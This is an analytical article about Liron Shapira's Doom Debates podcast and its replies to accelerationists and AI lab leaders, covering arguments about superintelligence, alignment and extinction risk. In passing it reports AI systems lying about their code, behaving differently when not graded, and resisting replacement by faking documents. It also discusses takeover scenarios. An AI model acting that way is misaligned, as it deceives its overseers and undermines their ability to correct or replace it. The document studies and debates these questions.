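# Doom Debates reaction episodes: Liron Shapira's replies to accelerationists and AI lab leaders

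## What the reaction episodes are and the argument they defend

Doom Debates is a podcast and YouTube show about whether superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all tasks that require thought, will lead to human extinction. Its host, Liron Shapira, is a software entrepreneur who runs Relationship Hero, a coaching company. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira recalls discovering Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 2007, as a 20-year-old student. Yudkowsky has argued for about two decades that superintelligent AI will by default kill everyone, and Shapira agrees with him on almost everything relevant to this question. Shapira started the show in June 2024. Two years later, *Doom Debates!*, the show's page on the podcast directory Play Podcasts, listed 167 episodes. He usually argues with guests, but in a reaction episode he plays or reads something an absent opponent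 said in public, pausing to answer it.

Shapira's P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, is about 50%. In December 2023, in the interview later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he gave that figure for doom by 2040. By mid-2026, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he gave it for doom by 2050, and he counted as doom any outcome that permanently forecloses more than 99% of future value. He holds the figure loosely and has long said that anything from 10% to 90% would do. He defends it by first arguing against very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has to be nearly certain that no route to disaster is possible, which Shapira finds indefensible, whereas he calls the 12% he attributes to Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, a sane estimate. This is a decent argument against 0.01%, but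 it supports 10% about as well as it supports 50%, as Shapira more or less grants. It also explains why he argues with people who dismiss the risk and not with those whose estimates are middling.

### Playing, stopping, answering

The first reaction came out on June 21, 2024. Three days earlier, the podcast Honestly had released *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), in which Michael Moynihan interviewed the psychologist Steven Pinker about several subjects, including what Moynihan called the moral panic around AI. According to the show notes reproduced by Play Podcasts, Shapira spent 28 minutes on Pinker's remarks, described himself as debating Pinker "in my head", and asked listeners whether they liked the format. Later reactions were much longer. The one about Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who regards AI as statistical modeling, runs 2 hours 37 minutes.

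Shapira tries to find the crux, a point of disagreement where changing your mind would change your conclusion. In July 2024, for example, he reacted to a video about solving the alignment problem by Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and fitness influencer. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In the hour-and-a-half episode, Shapira traced their dispute to Israetel's failure to consider that alignment might be technically intractable within the next 5 to 20 years. Shapira thinks it probably is. Discussing what a helpful superintelligence would do for us is reasonable for someone who shares Israetel's assumption that alignment can be solved in that time, but mostly beside the point for someone who doesn't.

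The method comes from double crux, a technique from the rationalist community in which two people look together for a claim that would change both their minds. Shapira is alone in the episode, so he has to infer what would change Israetel's mind.

Shapira (2026), in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, traced his reaction episodes to years of "hate-listening" to shows on which prominent guests dismissed the risk and the host agreed. A reaction gives the other side a voice, and he called the result "more of a fair fight". His audience is still much smaller than that of the Dwarkesh Podcast, a popular interview show. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* reports that, as of September 2026, Doom Debates drew over 20,000 YouTube watch-hours and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month, and it puts the Dwarkesh Podcast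 about 25 times higher.

Shapira complains separately that the people he answers are wrong and that they argue unfairly, with what he calls low blows. Either complaint can apply without the other, but he made both about Pinker, whose arguments he found shallow and whose approach to the discussion disappointed him. Unfairness also varies in degree, and Shapira tries to distinguish honest error from motivated reasoning and deliberate deception. For example, critics often say that Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centers. According to Shapira, Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty, with airstrikes as the last resort against a violator who refuses every peaceful demand to stop. Shapira started to call the critics' summary bad faith, then corrected himself because he thinks the people who repeat it believe it and merely have a motive not to check.

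He doesn't always manage it. In the title of an August 2026 reaction to an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he claimed that Altman "Is Gaslighting About AI Risk". Gaslighting implies intent, and a line-by-line review of an interview can show that a statement is false or misleading much more easily than it can show that the speaker knew it was.

Some reactions have a guest, though not the person under discussion. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, joined one on an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The episode's chapter list in Shapira's *Doom Debates* feed includes "Character Assassination & Low Blows". A second voice helps, but Stewart's job at Yudkowsky's institute makes him a poor substitute for Amodei. In September 2026 Shapira and the journalist Robert Wright began reacting to the week's AI news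 together, starting with *The Week in AI that Changed the World, With Robert Wright* (2026).

### The three claims

The argument behind the reactions is clearest in a session Shapira held on June 6, 2026, at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. He defended three claims against a series of challengers, and the audience raised flags to vote each challenger off. Shapira (2026) claimed that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't align the first ones, and that even with aligned ones the equilibrium is lethal.

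Shapira used "soon" to mean the next ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. He used "godlike" to mean that meeting such a system would feel the way our civilization of 2046 would feel to someone from the year zero. The first challenger, Igor, argued that training one might take more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence itself can't need that much power. Igor answered that nobody yet knows how to build anything so efficient, and guessed that it wouldn't happen before 2032. Shapira was happy to accept 2032. His window is wide enough that most objections about timing are compatible with his claim, and he claimed no insight into dates beyond what forecasters already publish.

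For the second claim, he gave the example of a student who cheats on a test. The teacher sees an A, but the student has learned nothing about the subject and got the grade by spotting inconsistent answers and a reflection in a mirror. He argued that labs mostly judge their systems by output, with only a shallow look inside, so a system can do well when graded and then do something else once nobody is grading it. A challenger named Ishan replied that a network starts out blank, so there is no original urge to harm anyone for training to cover up. Ishan said that when Anthropic's model Claude lies about the code it has written, it does so because its makers accidentally trained it to.

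I don't think this objection rescues the labs.

Neither example requires malice. In Ishan's, developers get something they did not intend, and in the other, a student cheats because the grader rewards the wrong thing. The objection is stronger against what Shapira said next. He set Claude aside and predicted that self-replicating, superintelligent programs are an attractor, a state the world tends toward, much as planets like Earth tend toward life. His precedent was the computer virus that spreads further than its author intended. Ishan asked for evidence that this is true of AI, and the flags went up before Shapira had given any beyond the analogies.

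Even if the second claim is right, it doesn't imply extinction on its own, since an unaligned system might be harmless. The argument relies on two older ideas to link misalignment to extinction.

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. For example, flipping one sign in the code of a chess engine that finds the best move would make it equally good at finding the worst. Peter Clarke, another challenger, denied that this carries over to superintelligence, saying that people value life more as they get smarter. Shapira answered that a system could take "all humans dead" as its target, compare the present world with it, and pick whatever actions close the gap. This shows at most that such a system is possible, so Clarke could accept it and still expect the systems we actually build to turn out kind. The thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't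 guarantee kindness, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to be harmful.

The alarm comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that the same subgoals, such as survival, resources and power, serve most goals. For example, a developer needs to clear a lot to build either a hospital or a parking garage, and the ants living there lose their home in both cases. Shapira also used ants in his reply to Clarke, who had observed that adults don't go around stamping on them. Shapira agreed that this is true while ants stay out of the way, but said that once somebody can use every cubic centimeter of space, the ants are occupying valuable real estate. Clarke replied that people leave valuable forests unlogged to protect the spotted owl. Shapira conceded that some AIs might set aside a habitat for humans, or a couple of planets, but he expected those AIs to lose out to rivals that kept everything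 for themselves.

That reply depends on competition, the subject of the third claim. If alignment works and every owner gets an obedient superintelligence, Shapira foresees an arms race less stable than the nuclear one. There would be dozens of parties with unknown arsenals, and at times one would be about to finish a shield, leaving the others a last chance to strike. He allows that a single aligned system (a "singleton") could get far enough ahead to keep the peace, or that all the parties could be intelligent enough to foresee the war and negotiate instead.

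Shapira's case that afternoon was weakest on whether a singleton would emerge. William, and then Marius, asked whether that would be the default if one lab led by a month or two and its system improved itself quickly. Shapira first said that his claim assumed several centers of power. Marius asked what justified that assumption. "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way," Shapira said, adding that a one-month lead would not be safe enough and that rivals might still sabotage the leader.

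It matters less than it might because of how the claims fit together. Marius called them a three-step chain, but Shapira regards the second as sufficient without the third, which is there for people who think alignment will go fine. The argument therefore needs the first claim and either of the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that superintelligence comes soon, a 50% chance that the first ones are unaligned and kill us, and, if they are aligned, a 25% chance that the competition kills us anyway. The total risk is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 50%. If alignment were completely solved, the risk would fall to 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If the third claim were dropped instead, it would fall only to 40%.

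Shapira calls the longer version of this argument the "doom train". It is a chain of claims leading to human extinction from AI, and each objection is a stop where someone gets off. *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (2026), Shapira's debate with the streamer Destiny, has chapters on some of the usual stops: whether AI could vastly surpass human intelligence, whether it could doom us, and whether intelligence guarantees morality. At LessOnline, Igor got off near the start, Clarke at orthogonality, and William close to the end. People who reject the conclusion often reject one another's reasons too. Igor's argument assumes slow progress, while William's assumes the first superintelligence will pull ahead before anyone can catch it.

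### When the target can answer

The obvious complaint about reaction episodes is that the host picks the clips and the target can't reply. Listeners can check the clips, since Shapira's notes usually link to the full original, but the missing reply is harder to make up for. Marius got his admission by refusing to accept a change of premise during a live exchange, which a recording of him could not have done. Some of Shapira's targets did respond, and Keith Duggar is the best test case.

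Duggar and Tim Scarfe host Machine Learning Street Talk, a technical AI podcast. On September 18, 2024, Shapira spent two hours responding to their video about whether OpenAI's model o1 can reason. He returned to one part of it a week later, and on October 8 Duggar came on the show to debate him, according to the notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. They began with Duggar's distinction between Turing machines and finite automata. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, so it can solve some problems only up to a certain size, however well it is programmed. Duggar argued that current language models are in the same class as finite automata and that this helps explain their limits.

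The concession, in a chapter titled "Liron Concedes on a Point!", came five minutes into the part on whether language models are Turing machines. Two minutes later they had moved on to whether anyone needs more than a megabyte of context, the text a model can take into account at once. Shapira probably accepted Duggar's formal classification but kept disputing whether it matters in practice. The concession was about computability and did not affect the case for extinction, but it settled a point from the original reaction, which took Duggar's presence to do. Shapira also promoted the episode with the surprise that Duggar's own P(doom) might be high, so the two, who had been arguing about reasoning, may have been closer on the risk itself.

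David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI, answered a reaction with his own response. Israetel offered to debate, appeared on the show in May 2025 (Metacast's *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*, 2025) and returned a year later. The gentlest response almost certainly came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In December 2024 Shapira reacted to an interview Aaronson had given Liv Boeree about his two years at OpenAI, under one of the show's harshest titles, which called the company's safety work fake, clueless, reckless and insane. The Doom Debates fundraising page now quotes an unsigned endorsement from someone whose podcast with Boeree got a point-by-point response from Shapira. The endorsement calls that response great, including the many parts that tore into its writer, though a fundraising page is likely to favor kind replies. On the same page Michaël Trazzi, a fellow podcaster, worried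 that a contest of doomers against non-doomers could make the field look like an apocalyptic cult, but he later decided that reacting to videos filled a gap and donated.

The people who came back were podcasters, academics and a fitness influencer, who had something to gain from arguing well or little to lose if it went badly. Shapira has also publicly invited Altman and Amodei, but as of February 2026 he had not heard from either.

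## Replies to claims that AI is too limited to be dangerous

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), rejects the argument for AI doom at one of its first steps. He thinks the world is too complicated for any single system to master, so AI will keep improving gradually, as it has for 80 years, and nobody will build the superintelligence Shapira fears. He doesn't argue that superintelligence would be kind or easy to control. *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (July 31, 2024) is Shapira's reply to an interview Casado had given the month before to Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution.

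### Casado's case

In the Cognitive Revolution interview *AI Safety Regulations*, Casado drew on his experience simulating physics at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and on the years he then spent building large computer systems.

He borrowed the idea of a heavy tail from computer systems, where a few kinds of request make up most of the traffic but most kinds are rare. His example was an IT help desk chatbot whose maker boasts that it answers 90% of tickets. If 85 of every 100 tickets are easy password resets, the bot has handled those and only 5 of the 15 harder ones, so people still do most of the hard work.

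Casado thinks self-driving cars followed the same pattern. A driverless car won a famous desert race some 20 years ago, and people declared the problem solved. After nearly $100 billion of investment, the economics of a robotaxi ride were still three times worse than Uber's. He expects companies to respond by changing the surroundings to suit the machine, as a farmer can plant strawberries in rows with visual markers to help a picking robot.

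Casado thinks language models share this weakness because they work by a kind of averaging. A model learns the patterns in a body of text and predicts roughly what an average person would write next, so it becomes less accurate where examples are scarce. He accepts that this can produce new things, but he thinks people did the hard part before training began, when they spent thousands of years observing a chaotic world and dividing it into concepts such as "rock" and "tree". The model uses those concepts, and he had seen at most hints of a machine forming its own.

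The rest of Casado's argument comes from physics. When a heavy liquid sitting on a lighter one is disturbed, the two mix turbulently, and physicists still can't predict the details after 30 years of trying. Casado reasons that a learning system should do worse than a purpose-built simulation because it has to discover the rules as well as apply them. He said he would change his mind if AI could predict such systems for longer than ordinary simulations can. That offer is fair, and more specific than Shapira acknowledged.

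### Intelligence as search

Shapira's main reply is that people get through the day without simulating the universe. The air in his house is chaotic, for example, but he can still walk down to the kitchen for a snack. He argues that people ignore what they can't predict and work with the many things they can, and that an artificial engineer could do the same.

In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the version of the episode with a transcript, Shapira talks about search instead of simulation, describing intelligence as hitting tiny, valuable targets in exponentially large search spaces.

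A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations, and only one opens it. A thief who guesses at random will need about five billion tries on average. But if each dial clicks faintly at the right digit, a thief who notices can set the dials one at a time, in at most 100 tries (ten per dial). She is at least 50 million times faster because she found some structure in the lock. An eleventh dial would multiply the first thief's work by ten but add at most ten tries to the second thief's.

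Shapira thinks the world has simple laws and repeating parts, and that a mind that notices them can skip nearly all the possibilities. His example was writing an essay. He put the number of possible essays at 10^1,000,000 and the number of examples a model has seen at a trillion (10^12), so the examples cover about one part in 10^999,988 of the possible essays. A model that still writes a decent essay can't simply be looking it up.

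This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a language model retrieves stored text, but Casado had already accepted in the interview that averaging produces new things. Shapira's definition also leaves a larger gap, because a program that plays Go superbly satisfies it even if the program can't book a hotel. AI can therefore be intelligent in Shapira's sense even if Casado is right that skill in one field doesn't carry over to the next.

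Shapira also argues that whatever finally solves self-driving should solve many other long tails of rare cases at about the same time. He thinks nobody can train a car on the last rare cases one by one, such as a street festival with its own rules of conduct, a truck carrying traffic lights, or a man who gets out of his car to argue. Coping with all of them takes a general understanding of the world, and a system with that understanding would cope with most other things too. As evidence that such understanding is close, he points out that the ape brain became the human brain through relatively few genetic changes. Today's models might need only a couple more ideas as good as the transformer, the design behind current language models.

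The comparison with apes is suggestive at best. Evolution added language late, to animals that already coped well with the physical world. AI developers have mastered language first, and it isn't obvious that getting from there to coping with the physical world is an equally short step.

### Cells and missing forecasts

Casado's case for safety is weakest on biology. Labenz asked what it would mean if models learned from raw data how genes and proteins interact, well enough to help find medicines. Casado said he fully expected this in specialized fields and called it "a little bit more insight". Shapira was incredulous, with some reason, since Casado had earlier said the cell was complex enough to fill a lifetime of study. Shapira asked listeners to imagine sharing the world with an AI that could more or less make its own bacteria.

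Later in the interview, in a part Shapira didn't play, Casado said he would favor action against a specific mechanism with massive destructive power, and that biology might provide one because organisms replicate. Together, his two concessions allow that a narrow system that can't drive a car could cause a catastrophe. AI could therefore be dangerous, contrary to his view, even if he is right that it won't become general.

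Shapira's most persistent complaint is that Casado explains whatever AI has just done and never predicts what it can't do. Shapira asked for the least impressive thing that AI won't manage in the next two years, which is a useful question for any skeptic. But the complaint depends partly on the choice of clips. Labenz had asked whether, by 2027, an assistant could take an invitation to an event in New York and book the flight and hotel. Casado predicted that such agents would get about 80% of the way and that people would then redesign websites to help them. Shapira's clip begins just after the 80% forecast and ends before the prediction about websites.

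Shapira didn't offer much of a forecast either. He described his prediction for the next generation of models as "a high uncertainty distribution", and said the missing ideas could take anywhere from one year to 50. He would say that uncertainty is enough to justify alarm, which is reasonable, but his own uncertainty makes it hard to fault Casado for vagueness. He also compared Casado's technical phrase for averaging to a racist's euphemism, and moments later accused Casado of a low blow.

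Doom Debates' *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* is a May 21, 2026 re-release with a new title and a short introduction in which Shapira says his claims have been aging well. The original recording, which runs 2 hours 37 minutes, is unchanged, and the re-release adds no other commentary or list of which claims came true.

In 2024 Shapira said that the main thing models lacked was the ability to look back at a first attempt, spot the mistake and try again, and that adding it might not take much. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a problem before answering.

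### Cantrill on engineering teams

In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Shapira (2025) responds to a talk by Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of the server maker Oxide Computer. Cantrill argues that building physical things is so complicated that no AI will outdo a team of human engineers. He thinks success depends more on teamwork, character and resilience than on intelligence, and he cites a case from Oxide's own work. Shapira writes in the episode notes that he completely disagrees.

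Cantrill has a point that even a brilliant plan made in advance is of limited use with hardware, since manuals are sometimes wrong and the fault may be somewhere nobody thought to look. But the qualities he lists matter to engineering because of what they lead people to do. A resilient engineer tries a ninth fix after eight have failed, and one who works well in a team brings in the colleague who understands the power supply. A machine that kept trying, and passed what it learned to a thousand copies of itself, would get much the same benefit without having any character.

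AI systems may not behave like that. Researchers can find out by giving them long, messy jobs, which makes Cantrill's objection easier to test than Casado's. Cantrill's objection also sets a high bar for danger, since a system could do a great deal of harm before it could build servers better than Oxide's engineers.

### LeCun on language models

The Casado episode includes an old clip of Yann LeCun, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun says that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. LeCun had chosen a bad example. Shapira had typed the question into GPT-3.5, got the right answer, and posted the result on Twitter, where it went viral. One correct answer is weak evidence, but Shapira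 added that models still answer correctly when you change the objects and the wording a good deal.

LeCun has nonetheless kept his general position. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarizes a conversation that July in which he called language models useful tools but a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI. He said they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He also objected that they use a fixed amount of computation for every response, though this objection was already weaker by then because models like o1 work for longer on harder problems.

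LeCun wants systems that learn an abstract model of the world and use it to plan. According to Thoughtful Technologist, which summarized a panel discussion he took part in, he says a language model will never clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher. Shapira had used nearly the same chore in the Casado episode, where he predicted that a robot able to unload a dishwasher was much less than a decade away. They could both be right, for example if a robot running on LeCun's kind of system does the dishes in 2030. Shapira already thinks superintelligence may require another idea or two, so LeCun's claim about language models affects when it arrives more than how dangerous it would be.

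LeCun's confidence about safety depends on a different claim, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He argues that people have that wish because of how we evolved, and that a machine needn't share it. Shapira doesn't answer this in the Casado episode. He says Casado disagreed too early in the argument for him to reach instrumental convergence, the usual reply, which holds that an AI could seek power as a means to other goals without wanting it for its own sake.

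AI could be dangerous even if LeCun is right that it lacks an evolved drive. Thoughtful Technologist's summary of the same panel mentions an Anthropic paper in which Claude resisted being replaced and faked documents. This is evidence that a model can resist its operators without such a drive, although it gives little indication of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

### What AI could do by late 2026

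These exchanges stem from a disagreement about whether present methods, perhaps with a few additions, lead to general ability. Casado expected progress to follow a sigmoid, a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off.

Progress hadn't leveled off by November 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Those tasks had checkable answers, and METR's tests lean heavily toward software. A taxi also needs to be far more reliable than 50%, so these measurements could miss a heavy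 tail of failures. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens Casado's argument.

Results in mathematics have weakened one half of his theory more than the other. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Shapira had been following such results for months. On May 29, he discussed a GPT model's solution to an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate*.

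A system that only reproduced what the average person would write next should not be able to prove something that experts had failed to prove for 35 years, so the averaging account is no longer a good guide to what these models can do.

However, Casado had also said that AI gets very good wherever fixed axioms narrow the search, and mathematics is the purest example. A computer can check every step of a proof, and the local smoothing proof was formalized in the proof-checking language Lean within a day. The result is much weaker evidence about how well AI can do work that lacks such clear feedback.

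The research group Epoch AI tested work of that sort in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own operations and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

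These results illustrate Casado's help-desk chatbot very well. The reliance on first attempts also counts against Shapira, who had expected a little extra "secret sauce" to fix that flaw. Still, a system that is stuck and one that is a year away from meeting the standard could both average 82% with no task fully up to standard. Two Claude models had already reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Together with METR's trend, this makes it seem more likely that AI is a year away than stuck, but Epoch would have to repeat the test to show it.

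The job market has so far behaved more as Casado would expect. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Amodei, who runs the company, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The lack of a rise doesn't refute what Shapira said in the Casado episode, where he called the general knowledge worker "one of the last things standing" and declined to say whether the last pieces would take two months, two years or 20. But it suggests that impressive abilities can spread for years before employers need noticeably fewer people. This should only slightly reassure someone worried about extinction, because a lab could automate most of its own research without changing the national unemployment rate.

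## Replies to accelerationists and Andreessen Horowitz

The founders of Casado's firm, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have a different reason for not fearing AI. They expect it to matter enormously and want more people to have it sooner. Andreessen made the case in "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay on the a16z website. He wrote that AI is at least as important as electricity and microchips, and called developing and spreading it "a moral obligation".

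Andreessen quickly dismissed the risk of extinction. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he argued that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive", any more than your toaster does. Andreessen (2023) added that people own and control it "like any other technology". But a chess program isn't alive either, and it can beat a person whether or not it wants to win. Shapira often points out that he can't predict such a program's next move but can safely predict that it will win.

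Andreessen attributed the fear of AI to moral panic, which he thinks every new technology provokes. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he divided the worriers into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of the hysteria. His venture capital firm invests in AI and stands to gain if it isn't regulated, so he is open to the same suspicion of self-interest as the Bootleggers.

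Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing, wants the same speed for stranger reasons. Under the name Beff Jezos, he founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants all technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he recalls starting it with Twitter discussions and blog posts while founding a company, because he thought culture decides which technologies people buy and vote for. He argues from physics that life and civilization capture energy and use it to grow, so a civilization should keep growing. Even if the universe does work that way, the growth might not include humans.

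His political argument is better. Hsu's interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* has a chapter called "Doomers Power Centralization". A pause on AI needs someone with the power to enforce it, and whoever decides who may build AI could be very hard to remove.

### Speed, spread and delay

Accelerationists tend to conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that the history of technology supports moving fast, that spreading AI widely is safer than controlling it, and that delay leads to deaths.

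An interview with Andreessen on The a16z Show opened with a version of the historical claim. In this version, productivity growth was three times today's rate in 1880 and twice today's rate by 1930, and then regulations arrived and people refused nuclear power, faster cars and a space program. By those figures, half of the slowdown came before the regulations that supposedly caused it. Nuclear power is still a fair example of a useful technology that people rejected largely out of fear.

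Andreessen now sits on the President's council of science and technology advisers, according to the think tank CSIS, which interviewed him in June 2026. In that interview, Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. The same week, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he said common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. That is a reasonable answer to worries about jobs, but it doesn't address the risk of extinction.

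Discussing the spread of AI, Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen that "it is really hard to do security without open source", according to an excerpt in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (Cowen, 2024). Some security experts hide their source code, while others publish it so that outsiders can find flaws. Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) also discuss what happens if a few labs dominate AI, in *Ben Horowitz*.

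The firm's founders also doubt that secrecy is possible. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported Andreessen's view that Chinese spies would find OpenAI an easy target. The summary of an April 2026 interview in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) calls secrecy a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. This argument treats nationality as evidence of theft. Weak security is a reason to stop relying on secrecy, but it is also a reason to improve security.

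The claim about delay is the most emotive. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. A debate with the e/acc founders Verdon and Bayeslord on the podcast Moment of Zen has a chapter on doomerism's "unpriced opportunity cost".

The number of lives lost by delaying AI can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. If AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If AI would prevent one death in ten, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough.

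Shapira would therefore accept the delay if it lowered his estimate of the risk from 50% to 49%. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% should refuse it even in the one-in-ten case, because the delay couldn't remove enough risk to justify it. So agreeing on the harm of a delay wouldn't settle their disagreement. A delay also might not reduce the risk at all. Labs might spend the year on safety, or a less careful rival might use it to catch up.

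### Horowitz on the bomb

Shapira's main reply to Andreessen Horowitz is *Ben Horowitz says nuclear proliferation is GOOD?* (Shapira, 2024), a 29-minute episode from October 25, 2024. He played clips from an interview in which Horowitz defended the spread of nuclear weapons and discussed open-source AI. The parallel is that if several countries with nuclear weapons keep one another in check, many people with powerful AI might too. Shapira was shocked and asked why anyone should take the firm seriously on AI regulation if it couldn't see the danger in nuclear proliferation.

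But Horowitz's view has a respectable academic version. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with tolerable losses, and they are often wrong. Against a nuclear power, even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs anything they could gain. Leaders who want to survive will see this even if they are neither wise nor kind, and a modest arsenal is enough to frighten them. More nuclear states would then mean more pairs of countries for which war is too dangerous. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out that Waltz attached the condition that the bomb should spread slowly.

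In Andreessen and Fridman's *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III* (2023), Andreessen similarly said that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. Von Neumann had favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal, which is some evidence that it is also dangerous for only one country to have the bomb.

Shapira also used clips of George W. Bush, John Kerry and Barack Obama to show that American leaders of both parties feared proliferation. That makes Horowitz's opinion unusual, but Waltz knew that most people disagreed with him, so the accidents are a much better reply.

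In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way down, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. Fear of retaliation could not have prevented an explosion, because nobody had chosen to drop the bomb.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. Deterrence made the incident more dangerous, because a country that relies on striking back has to decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

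Shapira also cited the risks of escalation, in which each side's precautions look to the other like preparations to attack, and of rogue actors who may not care about retaliation. His argument resembles that of Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years and stressed accidents, miscalculation and organizational failures. Arms Control Wonk called the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once.

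The arithmetic also supports Sagan. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%. The world's record of avoiding nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the annual risk is much below 1%. Governments also achieved that record while working hard to stop the bomb from spreading, and nobody has tried letting it spread freely. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine.

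Shapira then turned to what one chapter title calls "a16z's Disingenuousness", followed by a 45-second segment that Andreessen shares with Casado. Andreessen is the firm's most prominent advocate of speed, but he gets little time here, and Shapira has apparently never given him a full reaction. Disingenuousness is hard to establish, because Andreessen had taken the same position on the bomb more than a year earlier and the two founders may simply believe it.

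### From warheads to open models

The episode spent little more than a minute on rogue actors, although they matter most for AI. Deterrence works on someone you can identify who has something to lose, and a person who downloads an open model may have no known address. Waltz's condition of slow spread can't be met when anyone can copy the file in an afternoon. A developer also can't take back a model once thousands of people have it, whereas inspectors can count centrifuges and a government can give up its warheads.

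Unlike a warhead, an AI can also act on its own. A balance of power among owners only helps if they control their AIs, and Shapira doesn't expect them to. In the three-claim argument he defended at LessOnline, he predicted a lethal arms race even among owners whose AI obeys them, so he would still oppose wide release if AI were aligned.

Other differences between AI and hydrogen bombs support Horowitz's position. People could lose far more by being denied AI than by being denied hydrogen bombs, because AI can help treat illnesses and find flaws in a hospital's software. Defenders can use the same model as attackers. American restraint may also achieve little if, according to The a16z Show, Chinese open models are only months behind.

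Shapira would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, rather than leave AI to one company. This answers Horowitz's complaint about a few dominant labs but not Verdon's complaint about enforcement. Shapira's best precedent is nuclear treaties, which slowed the spread of the bomb without creating a world government. But those treaties had a scarce material to monitor. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which have so many ordinary uses that policing them would be more intrusive.

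Andreessen Horowitz's own *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* grants that surviving 80 years of nuclear weapons doesn't necessarily mean the world can repeat the experiment with AI.

### The 2023 debate with Verdon

Shapira had already argued much of this directly with accelerationists. In September 2023, nine months before he started the show, he joined Verdon, Bayeslord and others in a live audio debate on X. He released the nearly four-hour recording on December 30, 2025, as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025). His notes say that Verdon has been "too chicken" to debate him since, a taunt that seems inconsistent with Shapira's own complaints about low blows.

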